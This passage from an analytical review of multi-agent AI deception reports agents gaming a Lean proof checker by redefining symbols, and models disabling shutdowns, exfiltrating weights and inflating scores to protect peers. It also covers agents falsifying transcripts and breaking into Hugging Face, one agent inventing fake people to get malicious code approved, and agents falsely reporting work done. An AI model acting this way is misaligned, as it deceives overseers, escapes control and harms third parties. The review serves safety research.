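or about 14%, though no agent set out to mislead anyone. A final check against the original source that caught 80% of the affected reports would leave about 3%. (These figures are invented.) The checker would need access to the source, and if it ran on the same model as the other agents, it might overlook the same mistakes.

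Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter chain in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (first titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*), which covers 15 ways groups of agents can fail. An "engineer" agent read a technical report on a product and wrote an interpretation, a "designer" turned that into an advertisement, and a "product manager" polished the text. Only the engineer saw the original report.

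The researchers ran the chain three times for each of five products. GPT-5 scored the final advertisements from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated), and the product averages ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement left out an important limit, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools. Of the 61 departures from the reports, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, three were misrepresentations and two were fabrications.

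Leaving out a limit or exaggerating usually makes a product look better, so the errors tended to favour the seller even though no prompt asked for them. The test shows that the final text was misleading, but not how much the hand-offs contributed, because advertisements often exaggerate anyway and Huang and colleagues didn't compare the chain with a single agent that wrote directly from the report.

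A chain can also start when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat access, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise. In some of these cases, the agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

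An owner who trusted such a report would hold a false belief, but it is less clear that the agent gained anything or had seen evidence against its claim. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. An agent that reports success without checking makes an unverified claim. The claim would be a lie if, according to the log, the agent had found the information still there and then reported it deleted.

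Shapira and colleagues say they use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what the agents did and said. Their eleven case studies can't show how common false reports are, because the researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example to establish a vulnerability. Even a rare false report could do damage in a chain of agents, though, because the next agent may assume that work reported as "done" has been checked.

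### A trick copied from a shared record

Shared records can spread deliberate cheating as well as mistakes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple to unsolved. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Every agent's prompt said that proofs must be genuine and that attempts to bypass verification would earn no credit.

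Agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. DeepMind provided these channels, whereas OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident used an unsanctioned message board. When a proof passed the automatic checker, the system added its source file to the library. It also locked the problem so that no other agent could claim it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Agents could send complaints to a feedback address, but nobody monitored it during the run.

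The checker described in *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) was weak. It searched for forbidden keywords, matched parts of the code and ran Lean, but didn't fully check that a proof established the intended statement. It banned only four Lean commands, and agents could still use "local notation", which redefines symbols within a file. For example, if a conjecture stated that two complicated expressions were equal, an agent could redefine the equals sign so that it held between any two expressions. The conjecture would look the same but be trivial to prove.

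The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered the notation trick while working around a fault in how the checker read answers, and saved it in its notes as a breakthrough. Other agents found the accepted files in the library, worked out why they had passed and copied the method into their own notes. The trick also spread through private messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

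DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite the instruction not to cheat |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Continued to work on genuine proofs |

Fourteen agents therefore cheated and 24 opposed the cheating. The 14% figure understates how tempting the trick was, because most agents never noticed it. Of the 38 that noticed it, 37% used it.

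The agents that switched to submitting false proofs did so after seeing what happened to others. One decided that the warning in its prompt was a bluff, because the checker had accepted other agents' false proofs without penalty. Others that switched had kept losing problems to agents that put in a fraction of the effort. The first accepted proof locked a problem, so an honest agent couldn't recover it by finding a real proof later.

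Kumari reports that the researchers class this as specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal test of success while missing its purpose. It also fits the functional definition of deception, since the checker accepted unproved conjectures as proved and the cheating agents got the credit. The evidence that they deceived their peers is weaker, because any agent that opened a file in the library could see the redefined symbols. However, an agent that saw only the list of solved problems would have been misled.

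A single run can show that cheating may spread this way, and its logs can show which agents copied the trick and when, but one run can't establish how often this happens. The 100 agents ran on the same model and could learn of the same discovery, so they weren't independent trials. If prover-theta had missed the flaw, there might have been no cheating. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but doesn't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied.

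We also can't tell from this run which effects came from the library and which came from the race to finish first. DeepMind could test them separately by repeating the experiment with the library closed, and then with the library open but no locks on solved problems.

### Conformity and assigned roles

Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake without copying one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 30 agents started at the same time and 18 gave their working copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system that had limited capacity. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million jobs and the system accepted 117.

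Both results make agreement between agents weaker evidence that a claim is true, though neither result is deception. If 18 copies of a model make the same false claim, a reader may treat them as 18 independent sources.

Discussion doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17–36% of the time.

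Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a majority is wrong. Seven agents searched popular outlets that carried a false news story, and three checked specialist sources that had corrected it. In six of ten runs, the agent that summarised their findings concluded that the story was true.

In another of their tests, agents debated how to fix a faulty phone. The moderator changed its answer in all four runs where it started out right and the majority was wrong, and in three of the four where it started out wrong and the majority was right. Following the majority therefore corrected errors about as often as it caused them, though four runs of each kind are very few.

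Telling agents that one of them was an expert had an even larger effect. In a medical test, five agents handled a patient's case in turn. The second recommended the correct treatment. The third, prompted to act as a biased senior clinician, recommended the wrong one. The fourth checked the plan for problems such as allergies, and the fifth made the final decision.

Under the basic prompts, the agents chose the wrong treatment in none of ten runs. They chose it in all ten when the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, even with a warning that authorities can be wrong. Someone reading the final plan might think that an auditor had independently approved it. But the researchers supplied the bad advice, just as they had supplied the false news story, and no agent gained from having it accepted, so these tests show how a group can pass on a falsehood but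 don't show that the group deceives.

Conformity can also serve agents' interests. When Anthropic gave between three and eight competing sellers a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. In both cases, buyers might wrongly assume that the sellers were competing. Only the private agreement looks much like deception, since the price-matching was open to view.

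Huang and colleagues saw less collusion in a similar game, where prices rose or stayed high in four of 15 runs. Three of those four used a prompt that gave the sellers a patient personality focused on long-term rewards. The personality a designer assigns may therefore affect whether agents collude, even if the prompt never mentions collusion.

### Loyalty to other agents

An agent may also mislead people for another agent's benefit. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, report that every model they evaluated, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. The models deliberately introduced errors into their responses, pretended to be aligned, changed system settings to disable shutdowns and copied model weights out of the system.

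Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, also lists inflated scores among these behaviours. If operators plan to shut down a model that performs badly, another model can keep it running by grading its work too generously, so that the operators act on a false belief about its performance. Yang places this behaviour after self-preservation and blackmail in a three-stage framework, which organises earlier findings but doesn't report new tests of them.

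Some of the behavior in the Berkeley study isn't deception. Disabling a shutdown process is sabotage, whether or not it gives anyone a false belief. The inflated scores and deliberate errors are better examples, but in those cases one model misleads for another's benefit, as when a person lies for a friend. A definition that requires the deceiver to gain would exclude them.

"Loyalty" may also be the wrong explanation. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, which may lead them to treat deleting any working system as harmful. Models may also be imitating the many stories in human writing about people who cover for their colleagues. Researchers could test these possibilities by replacing the threatened model with a database whose loss would do as much harm. If models misled operators just as often to save the database, they would be resisting deletion in general rather than favouring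 other models.

### Simulated societies

The start-up Emergence AI studied larger groups in a project called Emergence World. It ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for just over two weeks, according to Desmarais (2026) in Euronews. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that agents running on Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's world was the safest. One world mixed several models, and Verdict reports that Claude-based agents there committed theft and intimidation, although they had followed the rules in a world of their own.

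The change in Claude's behaviour is consistent with conformity, but the evidence is weaker than in the other experiments. Agents in the same world react to one another, so each world amounts to one trial, and an early theft could affect everything that follows. The mixed world also exposed Claude to different threats, so the Claude agents may have been retaliating or defending themselves rather than copying others.

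The results also come from the company that was launching the project, and they mostly concern crimes and survival rather than false beliefs. To provide evidence about deception, Emergence would need to repeat each world several times and compare what agents said with what they knew.

### Can the deception be traced to one agent?

Huang and colleagues argue, as Anderson does, that groups of agents can fail in ways that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". But one of their experiments gives a clear example of deception by an individual agent.

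Two simulated drones collected points from squares on a grid, where each square was worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first drone had access to the values. It reported the available squares and their values to the second drone. The second drone chose a square, and the first then took one of those that remained. Both drones had to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

In one round, the best square was worth 2 and the next best was worth 1. The first drone reported them as worth 0 and 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, which left the better one for the first. The team still earned 3 points, the most possible in that round, so the false report only moved one point from the second drone to the first.

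The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values over eight runs. Its most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which suggests it was steering the other drone's choice. An investigator could trace the deception by comparing the values the first drone received with those it reported. But the deception also depended on a second drone that was competing for the same squares and could not check their values.

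An Anthropic experiment provides more direct evidence of intent. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring software would mistake it for the rival's own. An Opus 4.8 agent used a script that repeatedly killed rivals' processes and disguised it as a system health monitor.

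Anthropic gave the agents incompatible tasks, but the deceptive methods were their own. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones.

| Case | Who might hold a false belief | Did an agent knowingly mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising chain | Customers | Not shown; only the first agent saw the original report |
| False news and bad medical advice | The agent making the final decision | No; the researchers supplied the falsehood |
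| False reports of finished work | The agent's owner | Unclear; it depends on what the agent had checked |
| DeepMind's mathematical agents | The proof checker | Yes, the 14 that used the trick |
| Relay between two drones | The second drone | Very probably |
| Conflict over programming languages | Rival agents and their monitoring software | Yes, in the examples Anthropic quotes |
| Protecting another model | Human operators | Yes, by the Berkeley researchers' account |

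In every experiment with strong evidence of deception, at least one identifiable agent knew the truth. In the others, false information spread through the group, but nobody has shown both that it misled someone and that it persisted because it benefited the group. None of these experiments therefore shows that a group can deceive when all its members are honest.

Knowing which agent deceived doesn't fully explain why it did. The five agents that turned to cheating in DeepMind's run might have stayed honest if they hadn't seen others cheat without penalty. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that listing group risks can't show which interaction rules are sufficient to produce them, and that researchers should trace a group's behavior to specific rules. In DeepMind's experiment, that would mean changing one rule at a time and counting how many agents cheated.

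Researchers could also look for deception without a deceiver by training the advertising chain to increase sales. They would need to show that training made the chain omit more of a product's limits, that customers bought more because of the omissions, and that each agent reported those limits accurately when it worked alone from the original. The deception would then depend on how the agents passed on information, so testing them individually would miss it.

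### How open channels expose false work

In DeepMind's simulation, the agents that reported the false proofs found them in the same library that had helped to spread them. After losing a hard problem, the agent prover-beta examined the library and found the redefined symbols. It warned three other agents, filed bug reports and recorded that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the system's integrity. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with a test file but didn't exploit it. It posted a public warning and filed its own report before leaving the simulation.

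Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including at least two that had cheated, suggested repairs. Kumari reports that they proposed detecting redefined symbols and comparing the final theorem with the intended one in an isolated environment. These suggestions addressed the flaw better than a longer list of banned words would have.

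None of this stopped the cheating. The agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody read their complaints until later. Some agents may have objected because they suspected a test. One called prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat, although according to The Next Web, DeepMind had set out only to study how agents collaborate.

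A receiver needs other information to compare a lie with before it can expose it. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

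Communication also helped some agents end the conflict over programming languages. They explained their conflicting instructions, apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted it had behaved badly by hiding a program. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some an agent first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

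Deception can occur even during a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute with a performance contest. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted in its reasoning that it should not be seen choosing them for that purpose. The others accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. A human who read only the public messages would probably have thought the contest was fair.

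DeepMind's researchers recommend keeping communication channels but making them transparent and monitoring them. This fits the behavior of Anthropic's seller agents, which made explicit price agreements in private but could match prices without any direct channel. In DeepMind's case, closing every channel would have removed the record that exposed the agents' false proofs, and might not have stopped agents from finding the same flaw on their own.

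The researchers also recommend graduated penalties and ways to resolve disputes. Clark notes that the whistleblowers had no tools for either. But agents could misuse such powers. In Anthropic's experiment, agents could revoke one another's access, and in many runs one agent won by locking the others out. A mathematical agent with the power to delete false proofs might delete a rival's correct one. It may be safer to let agents suspend a disputed proof until a human or a stronger checker examines it, though false complaints could then delay honest work.

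## Have deceptive agents appeared in security tests and on real systems?

In July 2026, agents in two security tests took action against real companies and people. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and learned to falsify their records. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented people to win approval for malicious code. Nobody had told these agents to deceive, but it is hard to identify anyone they fooled.

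### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account of the first incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them read the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

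The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they all installed software from a shared internal store, and on July 8 an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

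Agents soon found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to get past the transcript check they expected.

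One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify their records or interfere with the scoring. Agents also searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. On July 10, one found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers.

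About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

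### Falsified records for a check that did not exist

The agents developed ways to make a transcript show something other than what had happened. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined expressed clear interest in doing this. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word appeared to return an obvious test word instead. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests like this. Agents discussed using the technique to fake a convincing success, but the investigators found no transcript in which an agent did so. Many agents stopped running before submitting an answer.

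The technique spread much as the false proofs did among DeepMind's mathematical agents. One agent posted a working version to the message board, and others copied and improved it. By the end of July 9, at least 30 agents had falsified part of a transcript. Some agents appear to have crashed their own runs while experimenting.

Poisoned agents also aimed to erase evidence that they had seen their flags. Some edited or deleted log files on their own machines, although they usually recognised that the scorer was unlikely to use those files. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries in its real transcript by July 13.

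In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning about falsifying transcripts concerned the automated scorer, not people. The agents didn't try to disguise this reasoning, even though it was in the same transcripts. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it.

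This lack of caution makes the reasoning more useful as evidence, because the agents showed little sign of writing it to impress a reader. It still may not fully explain why they acted, as Summerfield and colleagues warned about written reasoning in general.

The falsified entries don't seem to have deceived anyone, because the scorer didn't read transcripts and the investigators recognised the false entries they found. These tests were therefore only preparation for deception. The agents' belief about the scorer was the most consequential false belief in the incident.

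The tests still matter because people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts. An agent that falsifies its record to fool a program could also mislead those people, even if it hasn't considered them. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed subtler falsifications.

### Whom the agents might have misled

The scorer was only one of several possible targets. The table sets out the evidence for each.

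| Party | What agents did | Did it form a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym's scorer | Tested ways to falsify transcripts | No; it did not read transcripts |
| Automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Tried to make their activity look acceptable | Probably, where a check passed something it should have stopped |
| Staff at Hugging Face | Gave malicious submissions harmless descriptions | Not shown |
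| Owners of restricted datasets | Requested access, in one case through a stolen account | Possibly; some requests succeeded |
| Other agents | Sent wrong forecasts and confused one another's names | Yes, but apparently by accident |

Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. The functional definition of deception is very broad when applied to machines. A server that accepts a stolen password acts as if the account's owner had logged in, so almost any break-in with stolen credentials could count as deception. Whether agents misled people is a more informative question.

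Wijk and colleagues found that agents reasoned about deceiving people only rarely and weakly, but some did things that could have misled people. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Another described a malicious file as a test of a file format. Both descriptions were false and would have made the submissions look harmless to anyone who checked them. Wijk and colleagues don't report whether any employee read and believed them.

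Agents asked for access to private datasets, and a few received it. The people who approved these requests are the most likely to have acted on a false belief. One agent chose a stolen account because it looked well established and seemed more likely to win approval. Wijk and colleagues don't report whether that request succeeded, who approved the successful requests, or what the approvers had been led to believe.

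### False messages sent in good faith

Agents also misled one another, apparently without meaning to. The machines they ran on were reset from time to time, and agents tried to predict the resets. After two large waves of resets, one agent assumed that later waves would come at the same interval. It warned others that a wave was coming and persuaded some to speed up their plans, but no wave arrived when it had predicted. This was misinformation, since nothing suggests that the agent had reason to doubt its forecast or gained from the mistake.

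On July 13, an agent admitted on the message board that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and at least one agent worried that others might do so deliberately. Agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

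The false belief about the scorer had far more influence. The agent that started the message board told the later coordinator that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags, and the coordinator then organised hundreds of agents around that claim. Repetition made the claim look well established, but it came from agents' reading of the ExploitGym paper, not from any test of the scorer.

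Some agents gave up their own chances of passing because of this belief. Recruiters looked for agents that would risk ending their runs to gather information for the group, and told poisoned agents that they had no score left to lose. One poisoned agent hesitated, with a very large budget remaining, but agreed after others urged it. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the scorer, that agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen.

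The group stood to gain from that agent's false belief, so a definition based only on effect and benefit might count the recruiters' messages as deception. But the recruiters seem to have believed what they said, and nothing suggests that they used the claim because it was false, so Artiga and Paternotte's requirement about history would exclude this case.

### When agents held back

The agents also sometimes refused to deceive people. One found email credentials on a machine that agents had hacked and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It recognised that this could be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first complied.

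According to the first agent's notes, agent 38148C vetoed the email. Apparently the same agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and later discovered how to extract data from the company's servers. If so, it was willing to attack a company's computers but objected to manipulating a person. A single case can't show how consistently it or the other agents observed that distinction.

Ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one justified continuing by reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to contact anyone. This is consistent with indifference to oversight but is weak evidence that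 they planned to keep people uninformed.

### How far the investigation can support these findings

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis. It set the period they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

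The transcripts covered more than 95% of the agents involved in the relevant message board activity and a little over 90% of what those agents did there. Most were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search them and summarise what it found. They could check only part of its work, and the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught no deliberate deception in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

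The model's ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem. When it summarised the malicious change labelled as diagnostics, it didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second copy of the model reviewed that summary and suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcript entries, which the investigators discovered only on their final visit.

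These errors matter most for the finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people, because that finding depends on the same kind of search. The count of 96 falsified transcripts is a minimum for the same reason. The investigators looked at examples of both behaviours themselves, so they can be confident that both occurred, but less confident about how often.

The investigation also didn't examine how training produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they joined group projects so readily. OpenAI redacted some details of the research model's training. If earlier training had rewarded agents for fooling scorers, the attempts to falsify records would count as supplied deception, even though the test's instructions discouraged them.

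A controlled comparison could help identify the cause, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it on solvable tasks or tell it that the scorer would check only the flag.

### An agent that invented people

In the second incident, an agent did try to deceive people directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

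In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and researched its maintainers. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

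The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One person was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI identified no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

This is better evidence of an attempt to deceive than anything in the Hugging Face transcripts, because a fake supporter is useful only if someone believes the supporter is real. The agent also came up with the fake identities itself, whereas a CAGE defender picks its decoys from a menu. It adjusted when its first approach met resistance, unlike the selfish agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid experiment.

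By the functional definition, though, the main attempt failed because the agent didn't get the approval it wanted. The maintainer may still have believed for a time that the fake people were real. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. If the agent thought the maintainers were part of a fictional test, it still tried to make them believe something false, but the case would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

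AISI hadn't told the agent to deceive, but its test made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told agents to avoid social engineering. These conditions don't fully explain the result, because in some runs agents took unauthorised action even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

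The public record makes it unlikely that the incident was invented, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models. AISI, a government body rather than a developer, reported the activity to GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules and helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI's interpretation of the agent's behaviour has had less outside scrutiny. When AISI published its account, it was still working out the scope of an independent review by METR.

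### Why counts of incidents give no rate

METR had already collected similar cases for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both used deception and exceeded its authority, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the list avoids one of the main objections to laboratory studies.

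METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, which had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. It chose those 18 because they seemed the most interesting after a quick review, and a case in which an agent hid its cheating is more likely to seem interesting. The 57% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents deceive, or even of the share of incidents that involve deception.

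Suppose, for example, that a tester finds 100 cases of cheating, 20 of which involve deception, and publishes half of the deceptive cases but only a tenth of the others. Deception would then appear in 10 of the 18 published incidents, or 56%, compared with 20% of all the cheating. To find how often agents deceive, the tester would also have to count the tasks in which they didn't cheat. If there were 10,000 tasks in total, the rate would be 0.2%.

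The other incidents reflect how much companies disclose. METR took 21 from Anthropic's published safety documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. Anthropic may have tested or published more than OpenAI, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. The catalogue also omits any deception that nobody detected.

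METR's category of deception is also wider than the one used here. In its *june 2026 progress report* (2026), the category includes lying to users and erasing evidence, but also choosing methods that are less likely to get the agent caught. An agent can choose such a method without giving anyone a false belief.

The 7% of transcripts with falsified entries is a share of a known total, but that total covers only a selected group, because OpenAI had provided mostly transcripts that mentioned the message board. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents in total and no others had falsified anything, the rate would have been about 0.3%. Nobody has reported how many of the other agents falsified entries.

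AISI's figures come closer to a rate because AISI reports every run. Readers can calculate the number of Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions from its totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Agents running on Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised action in 21% of their runs. Some of the 19 actions may have misled nobody, so this isn't a deception rate. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The figure applies only to models with internet access and no cyber filters, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

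Comparing incidents over time is just as difficult. METR found no case before July in which an agent had effectively erased evidence from its logs. The Hugging Face agents altered new entries in their transcripts, which looks like an escalation, but investigators nearly missed the changes despite spending six days and about $400,000 worth of computing on that one incident. A similar search of earlier transcripts might find more such cases.

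### Gaming a test, or something worse?

Cotra, writing in her own name after the investigation, called the Hugging Face incident a major warning. She felt that it was more than halfway from the cheating on tests that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full takeover by AI. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She thinks the agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the scorer, and that they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on human investigators.

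A narrower reading is that the agents were gaming a test. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AISI's incident as part of a long history of machine-learning systems finding unintended shortcuts. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who gave agents the tools and access to cause harm.

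Her point fits the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI asked the agents to hack, many of their tasks were impossible, and they were trying to fool a program. This explains why they left their reasoning in plain view. It is a weaker explanation of why they were willing to sacrifice their own scores, since an agent interested only in passing its own test had no reason to do that. In the analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack, 21 cited helping their peers or strengthening the group as one of their motives.

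The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because an agent that deceives only to complete a task is still deceiving, and AISI attributes its incident to that kind of persistence. Neither reading establishes whether an agent that would falsify a record to fool a scorer would also do so to fool a person. The Hugging Face transcripts contain little evidence that it would, and the veto on emailing the researcher is some evidence that it would not.

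AISI's agent did target people, which weakens the view that such deception is limited to automated tests. But it ran mostly in different conditions and on another company's model, so its behaviour doesn't show what OpenAI's agents would have done. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. He was talking about agents that pursue their goals by unauthorised means, which doesn't always involve deception. Meta's model, for example, exploited a vulnerability at another company after a testing error gave it internet access.

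Cotra's forecast also requires agents to deceive the people who oversee them and to keep this up against determined investigators, and neither incident tested those steps. METR judged in an earlier review of incidents that an unauthorised deployment able to survive a high-priority effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities agents had shown. The July incidents are a good reason to recheck that judgement, since hundreds of agents coordinated for days, but they don't provide a way to measure "halfway".
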